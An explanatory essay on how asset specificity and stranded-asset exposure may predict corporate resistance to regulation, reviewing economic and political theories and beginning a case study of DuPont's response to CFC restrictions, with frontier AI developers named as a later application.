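# Asset specificity and stranded-asset exposure as predictors of industry resistance to regulation

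## What do asset specificity and stranded-asset exposure mean?

Asset specificity and stranded-asset exposure both describe what a firm would lose if a law, a new technology or a fall in demand closed off one of its lines of business. The first comes from the economics of contracts, and the second became common in the 2010s in arguments about climate change and investment. Political scientists use both to explain why some industries fight regulation while others put up with it.

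A diversified firm has many product lines, so one rule threatens only part of its value. For example, if governments ban chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the chemicals that thinned the ozone layer, a large chemical manufacturer that sells hundreds of other products can carry on with those and perhaps sell a substitute to its CFC customers. A single-business firm has almost all its value in one kind of asset. If governments stop the burning of coal, a company that owns only coal mines has no other business to rely on, and its mines are worth very little to anyone.

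CFC makers came to accept a ban, while oil and coal companies have mostly resisted climate policy. What they stood to lose may explain why they responded differently. If so, the same reasoning might predict how the companies building the most advanced AI will respond to rules aimed at them.

### Specific assets, quasi-rents and sunk costs

Asset specificity is how much value an asset loses when moved from its present use to its next-best use. Snyder (2024), in *Asset Specificity*, gives the example of an iPhone connector plug, which does not fit an Android phone. A delivery van has low specificity because it can switch from carrying newspapers to carrying parcels and earn nearly as much. A coal mine consists of shafts and conveyors in one piece of ground, so if burning coal is banned, the owner can sell some of the machinery and not much else.

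Kermani and Ma measured this in *Asset Specificity of Nonfinancial Firms*, using appraisals from about 400 American bankruptcy cases filed between 2000 and 2018. The companies had to estimate what their assets would fetch in a sale lasting six months to a year. Plant and equipment would have fetched 54% of its net book value (what it cost, less depreciation) in road haulage and 23% in coal mining, compared with an industry average of 35%. Estimates were lower where equipment was hard to transport, built to order or quick to wear out.

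The same data complicate the contrast between the chemical manufacturer and the coal company. Chemical makers would have recovered 24%, almost exactly what coal miners would. Appraisers valued the plants of one chemical maker, Lyondell Chemical, at $1.6 billion, against a book value of $9.4 billion. So if chemical firms gave up CFCs more easily than coal firms give up coal, the resale value of their plants is unlikely to be the reason. However, a firm may preserve more value by converting a plant to another product than by selling it.

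The figure for oil and gas extraction was 49%, which probably overstates what an oil company could recover under a strict climate policy. The appraised price of a drilling rig can depend on demand from other drillers, whom a rule against oil would also hurt. To predict political resistance, the next-best use considered must be one the rule doesn't affect.

Asset specificity originally had a narrower meaning. Klein (2009), in *Asset specificity and holdups*, defines specific assets as those worth much more inside one trading relationship than outside it. For example, in 1919 Fisher Body greatly expanded its capacity to make car bodies for General Motors, and it could not have switched that capacity to other carmakers quickly or cheaply. In the study of regulation, the asset is tied to a use rather than to a customer, and the government, like General Motors, can change the terms after the owner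 has spent the money.

The owner then risks losing the quasi-rent, which is what an asset earns in its present use beyond what it could earn in its next-best use. Klein, Crawford and Alchian (1978), in *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process*, give the example of a printing press. A publisher pays the owner $5,500 a day. The press costs $1,500 a day to run and would be worth the equivalent of $1,000 a day elsewhere. The quasi-rent is therefore $5,500 − $1,500 − $1,000 = $3,000 a day.

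Buying the press also costs its owner $4,000 a day, spread over its life, so the owner only breaks even at a price of $5,500 a day. The owner could recover $1,000 of that $4,000 by moving the press. The other $3,000 is a sunk cost, which no sale or move will return. Once the press is in place, the owner does better to keep it running at any price above $2,500 a day, even though nobody would have bought it expecting to earn so little. Someone else could therefore take up to $3,000 a day from the owner before moving the press became the better choice.

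A quasi-rent is different from a monopoly rent, which a firm earns because something keeps competitors out. Klein and colleagues point out that an owner can have either one without the other. A rule can destroy both, so any estimate of what a firm stands to lose should include both.

### Stranded assets

A stranded asset is one that loses much of its value before the end of its expected life because of a change in policy, technology or demand. For example, a coal-fired power station might close after fifteen years when its owner expected to run it for forty. Caldecott, in *Introduction to Special Issue*, notes that accountants use the term for an asset they must write down, while American and British utility regulators in the 1990s worried about the "stranded costs" of power plants that lost value when electricity markets opened to competition. He defines the term broadly to include "unanticipated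 or premature write-downs, devaluations, or conversion to liabilities".

Policy is only one cause of stranded assets. Caldecott's examples include new gas-fired plants in Europe, which were stranded when American shale gas pushed down the price of coal, and canals that lost out to railways.

Specificity is a lasting property of an asset, whereas stranding is something that happens to it. If a rule closes off an asset's present use, the owner can still turn to the next-best use, so the owner loses at most the difference in value between the two. A ban on newspapers would hardly reduce the value of a newspaper's van. A ban on coal could wipe out nearly all of a coal mine's value, and if the owner must pay to clean up the site, the mine's value in its next-best use may even be negative. A firm's stranded-asset exposure is the value its assets would lose in this way under a given rule.

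### Four quantities that "exposure" can mean

When someone calls a firm "exposed" to a rule, they may have any of four quantities in mind. The absolute stake is the money the firm would lose if the rule took effect, net of anything it would gain. The exposure share is the absolute stake divided by the value of the whole firm. The other two go into the calculation of the stake: the part of the loss that the firm could recover by redeploying its assets, and the gain it could make by selling a replacement for the restricted product. Put together:

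*absolute stake = value of threatened assets in present use − value recovered by redeployment − gain from a replacement*

*exposure share = absolute stake ÷ value of the whole firm*

Replacement sales count as a gain only if the rule causes them. If customers were going to switch anyway, the firm would have made those sales without the rule.

The figures below are invented, but they show how far the quantities can drift apart.

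| | Diversified chemical firm | Single-business coal firm |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the whole firm | $20 billion | $400 million |
| Value of threatened assets | $600 million | $400 million |
| Recovered by redeployment | $150 million | $100 million |
| Gain from a replacement | $150 million | none |
| Absolute stake | $300 million | $300 million |
| Exposure share | 1.5% | 75% |

Both firms stand to lose $300 million, and both can salvage a quarter of the threatened assets, but the rule would be a minor problem for the chemical firm and would nearly put the coal firm out of business. If firms lobby in proportion to the money at risk, the two should lobby equally hard, but if the threat to survival matters most, the coal firm should lobby much harder. A valuable enough substitute can also turn a loss into a gain. If the chemical firm's substitute were worth $500 million rather than $150 million,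 its absolute stake would be minus $50 million, and it would profit from the ban.

### Lobbying stance and lobbying intensity

Resistance also has two parts. A firm's lobbying stance is whether it supports, opposes or seeks to amend a rule. Its lobbying intensity is how much money and effort it puts into influencing the rule, whether for or against. A large lobbying budget does not prove that a firm opposes a rule, because a chemical firm with a profitable substitute might spend as much to bring about a ban as a coal company spends to prevent one.

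This is a problem in practice because records of lobbying spending are easier to find than records of lobbying positions. According to Influence Explorer's *Lobbying Methodology*, US federal lobbying reports list the lobbyists, the issues and bills, and the amounts spent. None of this shows which side a client took. Some states require more detail. In Colorado, a lobbyist's client must report whether it is supporting, opposing, amending or only monitoring a bill, according to Reinvent Albany's *Other States Show Whether Lobbyists Support or Oppose Bills* (2026).

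InfluenceMap, a think tank that tracks about 600 large companies, scores each company's position on climate policy separately from its lobbying effort. The Organization Score measures position, from 0 for full opposition to science-based climate policy to 100 for full support. The intensity score measures effort, and InfluenceMap's *LobbyMap Methodology* calls it "policy position agnostic". An intensity above 25 out of 100 indicates highly active or strategic lobbying, whether for or against such policy.

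### How researchers measure exposure

Outsiders can rarely see any of the four quantities directly, so researchers use proxies, which are observable measures they hope will track those quantities. Alt, Carlsen and colleagues (1999), in *Asset Specificity and the Political Behavior of Firms*, used research spending and the immobility of jobs to study Norwegian companies that lobbied for subsidies. Egerod and Justesen (2021), in *Asset Specificity, Corporate Protection and Trade Policy*, used the ratio of fixed assets to total assets to study which firms obtained tariffs against cheap imports. Sautner, van Lent and colleagues (2023), in *Firm-level Climate Change Exposure*, used earnings calls, in which managers take questions from financial analysts. Work on climate policy also uses carbon intensity and fossil reserves.

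| Proxy | What it records | Quantity it comes closest to |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed assets over total assets | Share of a firm's assets held as property, plant and equipment | Recoverable part (a high ratio should mean less is recoverable) |
| R&D intensity | Research spending relative to the size of the firm | Recoverable part, and perhaps the gain from a replacement |
| Job immobility | How hard it would be for workers to move to other jobs | Recoverable part, for labour |
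| Carbon intensity | Emissions per unit of sales or output | Exposure share, before recovery or gains |
| Fossil reserves | Coal, oil and gas that a firm owns and has yet to extract | Absolute stake, before recovery or gains |
| Mentions in earnings calls | Share of the conversation about a topic | A mixture of losses and gains |

The ratio of fixed to total assets is easy to compute but is a doubtful measure of specificity. It averaged 0.56 across the 1,030 observations in Egerod and Justesen's online appendix. A haulage firm with all its money in vans would score very high, though it could sell the vans quickly. Kermani and Ma object that the ratio measures how many fixed assets a firm has rather than how specific they are, and they found no significant correlation across industries between the ratio and their own resale figures. If a study finds that the ratio has an effect, the effect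 may well be real, but it is hard to be sure that it is due to specificity.

R&D intensity has a different weakness as a proxy for asset specificity. Heavy research spending can indicate specific assets because knowledge about one product is often useless for another. But firms with large laboratories are also the most likely to invent a substitute for the regulated product. High R&D intensity could therefore accompany both larger losses from regulation and larger gains, which should push a firm's stance in opposite directions.

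Carbon intensity and reserves are more closely related to the policy in question, but both leave out what a firm could save or earn and how much longer its assets will operate. Two electricity companies may emit the same amount per unit of power, one from coal plants due to close in three years and the other from plants it has just built. A carbon tax would strand far more value at the second company.

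The earnings-call measure covers more than 10,000 firms in 34 countries from 2002 to 2020. Here "exposure" means the share of talk about a subject. Unlike the exposure share defined above, it measures managers' and analysts' attention and not dollars. Its advantage is that Sautner and colleagues count talk of regulation separately from talk of opportunities. TotalEnergies and ExxonMobil, two oil companies with similar regulation scores, differ more than sevenfold in their opportunity scores. Emissions data alone would show little of that difference, and a researcher who used only the combined score would be adding possible losses to possible gains.

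### The three industries

**CFCs and the Montreal Protocol.** CFCs are synthetic compounds that were used mostly in aerosol sprays, refrigerants, foams and solvents, according to C2ES's *The Montreal Protocol*. In the upper atmosphere they destroy ozone, which shields people, crops and sea life from the sun's ultraviolet radiation. Scientists discovered a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985. On 16 September 1987, twenty-four countries met to sign the Montreal Protocol. The world was then making more than 1.8 million tonnes a year of the substances the treaty controls, according to UNEP's *Achievements in Stratospheric Ozone Protection*. The treaty reduces production and consumption in steps, with a slower timetable for developing countries. It now has 198 parties and covers nearly 100 ozone-depleting substances, according to UNEP's *Facts and figures on ozone protection*.

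**Fossil fuels and climate policy.** Burning coal, oil and gas releases carbon dioxide, the main cause of global warming. Governments try to reduce these emissions with carbon taxes, tradable emission permits, limits on power plants and vehicles, and subsidies for cleaner energy. Any temperature target implies a carbon budget, the total amount of carbon dioxide the world can still emit. If the known reserves hold more carbon than the budget allows, either the world misses the target or some reserves lose their value. The Carbon Tracker Initiative, a think tank, called the excess "unburnable carbon" in 2011, although Caldecott traces the argument to a 1989 book that almost everyone had forgotten.

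**Frontier AI and safety rules.** A frontier AI developer, such as Anthropic, Google or OpenAI, is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. Training uses enormous calculations on specialised chips to set the billions of numbers, called weights, that determine how a model behaves. The developers' main assets are the weights, the chips and data centres they own or rent, and the skills of their staff. A safety rule is a legal requirement meant to limit severe harm from AI, such as help with building biological weapons or the loss of human control over a system. Safety rules range from a duty to publish a safety plan, which might occupy a few employees, to a ban on training larger models, which would stop the activity that the developer's future sales depend on.

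## Why would a larger potential loss make a firm resist harder?

When a firm lobbies against a rule, it pays for a better chance of avoiding a loss. That chance is worth more when the loss is larger, so a firm with more at stake should be willing to spend more. This reasoning concerns the absolute size of the loss. The exposure share also matters only if losing the same sum is worse for a small firm than for a large one.

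### How much should a firm spend?

Suppose an asset is worth *V* in its present use and *R* in its next-best use, and would be worth *V′* in its present use under the rule. The owner could carry on under the rule or redeploy the asset, and would choose whichever was worth more. So:

*loss = V − (the larger of V′ and R)*

If the rule would also create sales of a replacement, subtracting that gain gives the absolute stake.

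For example, a product line might be worth $2 billion now, $300 million under a near-total ban, and $500 million if the firm converted its plants to make something else. The firm would convert them and lose $1.5 billion. If the plants were easier to convert and the line were worth $1.8 billion after conversion, the firm would lose only $200 million.

Under a mild rule, the firm's loss doesn't depend on *R*. If the rule only required inspections, the line might still be worth $1.9 billion. The firm would keep making the product and lose $100 million, whether conversion would have saved $500 million or $1.8 billion. Asset specificity should therefore predict resistance to bans much better than resistance to mild rules.

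A risk-neutral firm treats a 10% chance of losing $100 million as equivalent to losing $10 million for certain. It would pay at most the size of its loss multiplied by how much lobbying lowers the probability of the rule. If lobbying cut that probability from 60% to 56%, a firm facing a $1.5 billion loss would pay up to 4% of $1.5 billion, or $60 million.

The firm would usually spend less than this maximum. Suppose the first $10 million of lobbying cuts the probability by three percentage points, the next $10 million by one point, and the next by half a point. Those reductions are worth $45 million, $15 million and $7.5 million to the firm, so it should stop after spending $20 million. If it stood to lose only $500 million, the same reductions would be worth $15 million, $5 million and $2.5 million, and it should stop after $10 million.

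Take two firms that each own this $2 billion product line. One is a diversified firm worth $100 billion, and the other has no other business. Each would lose $1.5 billion, so their exposure shares are 1.5% and 75%. But if lobbying works equally well for both, each should spend $20 million, because the calculation doesn't include the value of the rest of the firm.

### Sharing the stakes with others

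The calculation also treats each firm as if it were alone, but a rule usually affects many firms, and all of them benefit if one pays to defeat it. The political scientist James Q. Wilson argued in 1980 that the politics of a rule depend on whether its costs and benefits are concentrated on a few people or spread over many. A limit on air pollution typically has concentrated costs and diffuse benefits. Wilson called this entrepreneurial politics, because someone, such as a campaigner, has to organise the people who would benefit. A subsidy for one industry has concentrated benefits and diffuse costs, so it meets little opposition (client politics). If both are concentrated, organised groups fight each other (interest-group politics). If both are diffuse, the outcome depends on public opinion (majoritarian politics).

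A firm has more reason to lobby when the loss is concentrated on it than when many firms share the loss. If a single firm would bear the whole $1.5 billion loss, the first $10 million of lobbying is worth $45 million to it. If a thousand firms would lose $1.5 million each, the same lobbying is worth only $45,000 to each, so none would pay for it alone and each would prefer the others to pay. The industry may therefore put up no resistance unless it has a trade association that can collect the money.

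How much a firm spends may also depend on its opponents. Hillman and Riley (1989), in *Politically Contestable Rents and Transfers*, modelled contests in which some contenders value the outcome more than others. Those who value it least tend to stay out, which helps to explain why few take part and why they spend little compared with what is at stake. A firm with a very large stake might therefore spend modestly because nobody is seriously opposing it, and its lobbying intensity would then understate how much it cared about the rule.

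### Does the rest of the firm matter?

Four things could make the single-business firm behave differently from the diversified one: the danger of bankruptcy, managers' fear for their jobs, a shortage of funds, and the diversified firm's need for regulators' goodwill in its other businesses.

Bankruptcy adds to the loss only if the failure itself destroys value, for example through hasty sales of assets. In *How Costly is Financial (not Economic) Distress?*, Andrade and Kaplan (1998) studied companies that took on heavy debts in the late 1980s and then struggled to repay them. They estimated that financial distress cost about 10% of a firm's value, and at most 23%. For the $2 billion firm, that would add $200 million to $460 million to the $1.5 billion loss. Even at the top of the range, the third $10 million of lobbying would be worth only $9.8 million, so the firm should still stop at $20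 million. The figure could differ for a firm whose product the government has banned, because the companies in the study had too much debt but still had a business. But bankruptcy costs of this size would not make a firm resist many times harder.

Debt can reduce a firm's incentive to lobby. Suppose the $2 billion firm owes lenders $1 billion. If the rule leaves it with assets worth $500 million, shareholders lose their $1 billion and lenders lose the other $500 million. Managers who cared only about shareholders would value a four-point cut in the probability of the rule at $40 million instead of $60 million.

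There is some evidence that firms in trouble lobby more. Adelino and Dinc (2014), in *Corporate distress and lobbying*, found this among non-financial firms in early 2009, when the US government was offering a large economic stimulus. They judged a firm's financial health by the price of insurance against its default. However, these firms had a chance of obtaining public money, and firms in danger might not fight as hard against a rule.

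Managers have a more personal reason to care about the exposure share. They usually have only one job, whereas a shareholder can own shares in fifty companies, and a coal executive's knowledge of mining may be worth little elsewhere. If the rule would close the firm, its managers might spend more of the shareholders' money on lobbying than the loss formula would justify. Managers of a diversified firm could expect to move to another division.

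Economists call it an agency problem when managers, who are supposed to act as the shareholders' agents, serve their own interests instead. *Motivations for Corporate Political Activity* (2016) compared donations by chief executives with donations by their companies' political action committees, funds that give money to candidates. Across more than 6.8 million observations, it found that both business strategy and managers' own interests may motivate the donations. This makes it plausible that managers' own interests also affect how hard firms resist regulation, but campaign donations are only a small part of that resistance.

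A shortage of funds would have the opposite effect. A small firm may find it harder to borrow for a long campaign, and its money may achieve less. Dorobantu, Kaul and Zelner (2016), in *Non-Market Strategy*, reviewed research in which large, diversified firms with spare resources found it easier to influence politicians because they had more credibility and bargaining power. According to *Lobbying for Capital Tax Benefits and Misallocation of Resources*, large firms in industries that depend on outside finance accounted for most of the increase in US lobbying during the 2007–09 financial crisis. Need may therefore not lead to lobbying if a firm lacks the means. In the example, though, $20 million is only 1% of the smaller firm's value, so it could probably find the money.

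The diversified firm's $98 billion of other business could matter much more, because some of it may need permits, safety approvals or government contracts. If fighting the rule annoyed officials enough to reduce the value of that business by 0.1%, the firm would lose $98 million, more than the $60 million it could hope to gain from lobbying, so it would do better to stay quiet. The single-business firm does not face this risk because it has no other business.

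It is hard to say how often this happens. Shaffer and Hillman (2000), in *The development of business–government strategies by diversified firms*, found that business units within a diversified firm argue over which policies the firm should support, who should bear the costs of complying, and whether units or headquarters should represent it in politics. So the division that makes a threatened product does not automatically set the whole firm's lobbying position. This finding does not show that regulators punish opposition or that firms fear they will.

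If exposure share predicts resistance, single-business firms may be resisting more than their losses justify, or diversified firms may be resisting less than theirs justify. The loss formula alone doesn't predict either pattern.

### Why declining industries lobby harder

The formula also treats the potential loss as fixed, but competition can change how much a firm gains from winning. Baldwin and Robert-Nicoud (2007), in *Entry and Asymmetric Lobbying*, modeled this effect to explain why the most protected industries in the United States and Europe, such as textiles, steel and shipbuilding, have been in decline for decades. This is puzzling because growing industries should have more money for lobbying, and politicians should value their contributions just as much.

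In the model, each industry has many firms and switches randomly between high and low demand. An industry can offer the government political contributions in return for a subsidy. The government cares about contributions and general welfare, so the industry must pay enough to make up for the harm the subsidy does to everyone else. If no new firms can enter, every industry finds lobbying worthwhile. Raising a subsidy slightly above the level that is best for society transfers a lot of money to firms while reducing total welfare only a little, so firms can compensate the government and still gain.

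The result changes when new firms can enter the industry. A new firm must first sink a fixed sum, say $100 million, into things like product development, training and advertising. When demand is high, new firms enter until each firm in the industry is worth $100 million. If the industry then won a subsidy that raised this value to $110 million, more firms would enter, and competition would push each firm's value back down to $100 million, leaving the original firms no better off.

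Baldwin and Robert-Nicoud write that "losers lobby harder". When demand is low, each firm might be worth $60 million, while entering the industry costs $100 million. A subsidy that raised each firm's value to $70 million would attract no new firms, so the existing ones would keep the full benefit. More subsidy could help them until they were worth $100 million each.

The gap between $60 million and $100 million depends on the cost of entry being sunk. In the model, firms must either keep using their capital in the same industry or abandon it. If they could instead recover $90 million by moving it elsewhere, firms would leave until those that remained were worth about $90 million. Lobbying could then raise each remaining firm's value by only about $10 million before new firms entered. Asset specificity therefore raises the maximum amount that firms in a declining industry can gain from lobbying.

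The model has another equilibrium (a stable pattern of behaviour) in which growing industries lobby too. If lobbying has already attracted extra competitors, firms would lose by stopping. But the extra competitors make everyone worse off when demand falls, so Baldwin and Robert-Nicoud expect firms not to start lobbying. If newcomers can also receive the subsidy for a while before helping to pay for it, existing firms lose by lobbying in good times. Gene Grossman and Elhanan Helpman argued in 1996 that this free riding, rather than entry itself, stops growing industries from lobbying.

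If demand falls permanently, protection won by lobbying delays the industry's decline but doesn't stop it. Firms close over time, and under realistic assumptions the industry eventually disappears.

Although the model is about subsidies, a severe rule could have much the same effect as a fall in demand. If a rule cut the value of firms in a growing industry from $100 million to $60 million, nobody would enter, and existing firms would keep the whole benefit of weakening the rule. So an industry might seek few favours while it grows and still fight hard against a rule that would devalue what its firms have already built. Barriers to entry would also give a growing industry a reason to seek favours. Baldwin and Robert-Nicoud mention medicine, where the profession controls the standards that newcomers must meet.

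They also describe early regressions that Baldwin and others ran on American data, which tested whether a fall in demand increased lobbying more in industries with more sunk capital. In some versions of the analysis it did. A fall in demand had no statistically significant effect by itself. The pattern fits the model, but this was work in progress and the effect did not appear in every version, so it is only weak support. (Later sections cover larger tests.)

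Governments might also protect declining industries out of sympathy. Baldwin and Robert-Nicoud object that the real wages of unskilled American workers fell substantially in the 1980s, but only a small, well-organised minority, such as clothing workers, got help.

Another explanation is loss aversion, the tendency to weigh a loss more heavily than an equal gain. In *The effects of loss aversion on trade policy*, Tovar (2009) found that protection responds more to losses than to gains, and estimated that a loss counts about twice as much. In *Trade Policy and Loss Aversion*, Freund and Ozden (2008) present a model in which trade policy favours loss-making industries regardless of how much anyone lobbies, so protection for declining industries does not prove that they lobby harder.

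Lobbying records would not fully settle the matter either, since Tovar also found evidence of loss aversion in the formation of lobbies. A better test would compare growing industries that are easy for new firms to enter with those that are hard to enter. Baldwin and Robert-Nicoud's model predicts more lobbying in the industries that are hard to enter, while loss aversion gives no reason to expect a difference.

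### Existential politics

The political scientists Jeff Colgan, Jessica Green and Thomas Hale proposed in 2021 that climate politics is a long struggle between two groups of asset holders. One group holds climate-forcing assets, such as oil fields and beef farms, which contribute to global warming. The other holds climate-vulnerable assets, such as coastal homes and fisheries, which lose value because of it. Policies that protect one group's assets tend to devalue the other's.

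The theory also assumes that more valuable assets bring more political power. Their owners have more money for lobbying, and governments are reluctant to damage an important industry even when it doesn't lobby. A policy can therefore weaken its future opponents. If a carbon tax reduces the value of coal companies, they will have less power to resist the next one.

Colgan, Green and Hale place asset holders on a spectrum according to what they own and how easily they could change it. Oil companies are near one end because their reserves, drilling technology and refineries are valuable only if people keep using oil. Insurers are near the other end because they pay for storm and flood damage and cannot easily avoid it. Many investment funds are in the middle because they own some of each kind of asset and can quickly trade one for the other.

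A mining company can avoid a future loss from climate policy by selling its coal mine, but the buyer then has the same reason to oppose the policy. If buyers already expect a strict policy, the seller must accept a low price and doesn't escape the loss. Only converting an asset to another use removes an owner's interest in defending the old use.

In this theory, politics becomes "existential" when something centrally important to an actor might disappear completely. Ordinary distributional conflicts involve smaller adjustments, such as lower wages, or the loss of something replaceable. Exposure share is therefore important, because only a firm with a high share faces elimination. However, the theory doesn't specify how much harder such a firm will fight.

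The size of a potential loss may explain the behaviour of workers and towns better than that of shareholders. Bełchatów, a Polish town of about 60,000 people, has power stations that generate a fifth of the country's electricity. The company that runs them and the coal mine employs 8,000 residents, and the rest depend on it indirectly. An investor can sell coal shares and buy others, but a town would find it much harder to replace its main industry. A company that can call on these workers and residents may have much more political support than its own losses would suggest.

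Colgan, Green and Hale expect an actor to "flip" when the balance of its assets shifts from one kind to the other, or when it expects this shift. Car makers traditionally opposed climate policy, but some that hope to profit from electric vehicles now support measures they once resisted. A trade association can change sides if enough of its members do. The theory uses assets as a first approximation of an actor's position and allows that culture and institutions also matter. Norway, for instance, is relatively favourable to climate policy despite its oil. It has also moved much of its oil wealth into an investment fund, which is far easier to redeploy than an oil field.

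Paterson, in *Asset Revaluation and Beyond*, doubts that owners of climate-vulnerable assets can be a strong opposing force. Greenhouse gases take a decade or more to have their full effect, and replacing equipment such as the gas heating in 25 million British homes would take at least another decade. By the time coastal homeowners feel their property is in grave danger, it will be too late to save it by cutting emissions. Owners of vulnerable assets also have little record of effective action. The Maldives has campaigned eloquently at UN climate talks, but its emissions rose from 0.77 to 3.04 tonnes of carbon dioxide per person between 1990 and 2016 as it promoted tourism.

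Paterson suggests that the real rivals to fossil fuels are "climate saving assets", such as wind farms, public transport and more efficient buildings. Owners of these assets profit from climate policy now, so they have both a reason and the money to defend it. This seems to better explain why a firm might change its position. A car maker probably does so because it has electric cars to sell, not because its factory is near the sea. The calculation of the absolute stake counts such products as the gain from a replacement.

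Attachments to an industry can also fade. Paterson observes that people from British mining communities often feel nostalgic about coal, but many opponents of new mines come from the same tradition. This suggests communities may resist losing an industry without wanting it back once it has gone. Resistance before a rule takes effect could therefore be a poor guide to later demand for its repeal.

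### Lobbying or taking ownership

Firms with specific assets have other ways to protect themselves. A power station built beside a coal mine might depend on that mine for all its fuel. The mine's owner could raise the price and take some of the power station's quasi-rent. The power company could prevent this by buying the mine and bringing the transaction inside the firm, which economists call internalisation. It could also ask the government to cap the price of coal.

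Sawant (2012), in *Asset Specificity and Corporate Political Activity in Regulated Industries*, argues that lobbying and internalisation are substitutes when assets are highly specific, since favourable policy can also protect the owner. A firm will choose lobbying when it costs less. The costs include transaction costs, such as those of reaching a political bargain and making sure the other side keeps to it. Firms can reduce these costs by working through policy networks, which are lasting relationships among companies, officials and others involved in an area of policy.

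If this is right, two firms with equally specific assets may lobby very different amounts because one of them has already bought its supplier. A study that measured only asset specificity and lobbying would then find a weaker relationship than expected. The argument applies less well when the threat comes from the government. An electricity company can buy a coal mine to secure its supply, but it can't remove the threat of a coal ban through an acquisition. Internalisation should therefore reduce lobbying about prices and contracts with business partners more than it reduces resistance to a ban.

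The review by Dorobantu and colleagues adds that firms can regulate themselves. An industry may adopt voluntary standards because it expects the government's rules to be stricter or less efficient. A firm with a large stake could therefore spend modestly on lobbying while working hard to avoid a rule.

### What would count against each theory?

These explanations are often compatible. An oil company facing a ban has a large absolute stake and sunk capital, and it faces a threat to its survival, so its opposition does little to show which of these matters most. Cases where the explanations predict different behaviour are more informative.

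| Explanation | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Loss formula alone | Firms with the same absolute stake and the same chance of influencing a rule spend equally on it, whatever their size | Single-business firms consistently outspend diversified firms that have the same stake |
| Bankruptcy or managers' jobs | With the stake held constant, a higher exposure share leads to harder resistance | Firms that could survive a rule fight it as hard as firms that could not |
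| Regulators' goodwill | Diversified firms hold back when officials have power over their other products | Diversified firms oppose rules just as openly when those officials control their other products |
| Baldwin and Robert-Nicoud | Falling fortunes increase lobbying most where capital is sunk, and growing industries open to newcomers seek few favours | Falling fortunes have the same effect where capital is easy to move, or open, growing industries lobby as hard for favours as closed ones |
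| Colgan, Green and Hale | Resistance grows as elimination becomes more likely, and firms change sides as their assets change | Firms go on opposing a policy long after most of their value has come to depend on it |
| Sawant | Among firms with equally specific assets, those that own their suppliers or customers lobby less | Those firms lobby as much as others, even where lobbying is costly |

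## How much did CFC producers stand to lose?

CFCs were a small part of DuPont's business, although the company dominated the CFC industry. In the mid-1970s it had more than half of American CFC production capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's, according to Maxwell and Briscoe's *There's Money in the Air* (1997). In April 1988 it still supplied about a quarter of the world's CFCs, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Food Package Industry to Cut Ozone Threat*.

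### The size of DuPont's CFC business

The world CFC market was worth $2.7 billion a year in 1988, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry*. DuPont produced a quarter of the tonnage, so if its share of sales was the same, it sold about $675 million of CFCs a year.

Output figures provide a partial check on DuPont's CFC revenue. When the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) began to ration CFC production, it gave each American producer an allowance based on its 1986 output. According to FindLaw's copy of the rules, DuPont's allowance was 33.8 million kilograms of CFC-11 and 64.8 million of CFC-12, the two most widely used compounds. *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (Andersen, Sherman and colleagues, 2018) gives a late-1980s CFC price of $1.30 to $1.75 a kilogram.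 At those prices, the two compounds brought in between $128 million and $173 million a year. If the figure of $675 million for DuPont's annual CFC revenue is right, most of that revenue came from factories abroad and from other compounds such as CFC-113, which electronics companies used to clean circuit boards.

Writers on the ozone treaty often put CFCs at about 2% of DuPont's revenue, a figure that seems to come from the company itself. Reliable Plant's *DuPont advocates accelerated phaseout of HCFCs*, a 2007 trade-press item that reads like a DuPont press release, puts the share at less than 2% but gives no year or accounts. Maxwell and Briscoe, who had help from DuPont officials, give no percentage, and no scholarly or contemporary source for the figure has turned up. It is still plausible, because if CFC sales were $675 million, 2% implies total revenue of about $34 billion, which is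 roughly right for DuPont in the late 1980s.

The total was that large partly because DuPont had bought the oil company Conoco in 1981. The purchase made DuPont a major oil company as well as a chemical one, according to The Pop History Dig. It also lowered the exposure share, although the CFC business had not changed. In the 1970s the share must have been higher, but probably still only a few percent.

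These figures are for sales. A ban would have cost DuPont the profit on them, which was small for much of this period.

### Resistance from 1974 to 1985

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorine from CFCs would destroy ozone in the upper atmosphere. DuPont promised to stop making CFCs if credible research showed they were a significant threat to health or the environment. *DuPont and the Limits of Corporate Environmentalism* (Rome, 2019) dates the promise to 1974. The company repeated it in a New York Times advertisement in June 1975, according to *Du Pont*, a hostile account by Greenpeace.

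The pledge would bind DuPont only once somebody proved harm, and in the meantime the company argued against any rule. It joined other chemical companies in spending $3–5 million on academic research and asked Congress and regulators to wait two or three years for the results. It also warned of the costs, estimating that industries connected with CFCs contributed more than $8 billion a year to the American economy and employed over 200,000 people. DuPont's customers accounted for most of that money and those jobs.

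Irving Shapiro, who became DuPont's chief executive in 1974, thought outright opposition to environmental laws did the industry more harm than good. Under him, DuPont helped draft the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976. In 1980 it broke with the chemical industry's trade association to support Superfund, a law that makes companies pay to clean up hazardous waste sites. But as Maxwell and Briscoe point out, DuPont went on resisting rules aimed at its own products.

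In 1975, three years before the United States banned most aerosol uses of CFCs, Johnson Wax announced that it would stop using them in its sprays. Other large companies followed, which put up to 25% of DuPont's CFC business at risk. These changes came too quickly for DuPont to bring a less harmful propellant of its own to market.

In 1980 the EPA proposed to regulate the other uses of CFCs, and eventually to ban them. DuPont helped organise the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, a trade association of producers and users, to fight the proposal. Regulatory pressure soon eased, as the Reagan administration was unsympathetic to new rules and the National Academy of Sciences cut its estimate of future ozone loss from 16% to between 2% and 4%.

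DuPont then stopped funding its research on substitutes. Its scientists had identified several by the late 1970s, but all were too toxic or too expensive. Richard Heckert, who later became chairman, explained that customers would not pay more for a substitute while they could still buy CFCs.

### The change from 1986 to 1992

The discovery of the ozone hole in 1985 revived pressure for new rules, and CFC output was growing again. The main Western and Japanese companies' production of CFC-11 and CFC-12 had fallen from about 813,000 tonnes in 1974 to less than 600,000 in 1982, but it was back to 806,000 by 1987 (McDonald 1989, *International Aspects of Restrictions on Ozone-Depleting Substances*). In June 1986 two DuPont scientists, Joe Steed and Mack McFarland, began to study the effects of this growth. They found that it would cause significant ozone loss in almost every scenario they tested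 and recommended holding production at its existing level.

In September 1986 DuPont announced its support for an international limit on CFC emissions, though it still saw no immediate danger at current levels. It said there was no market or regulatory incentive to commercialise most of the substitutes, and estimated that with the right incentives they could be available in volume in about five years.

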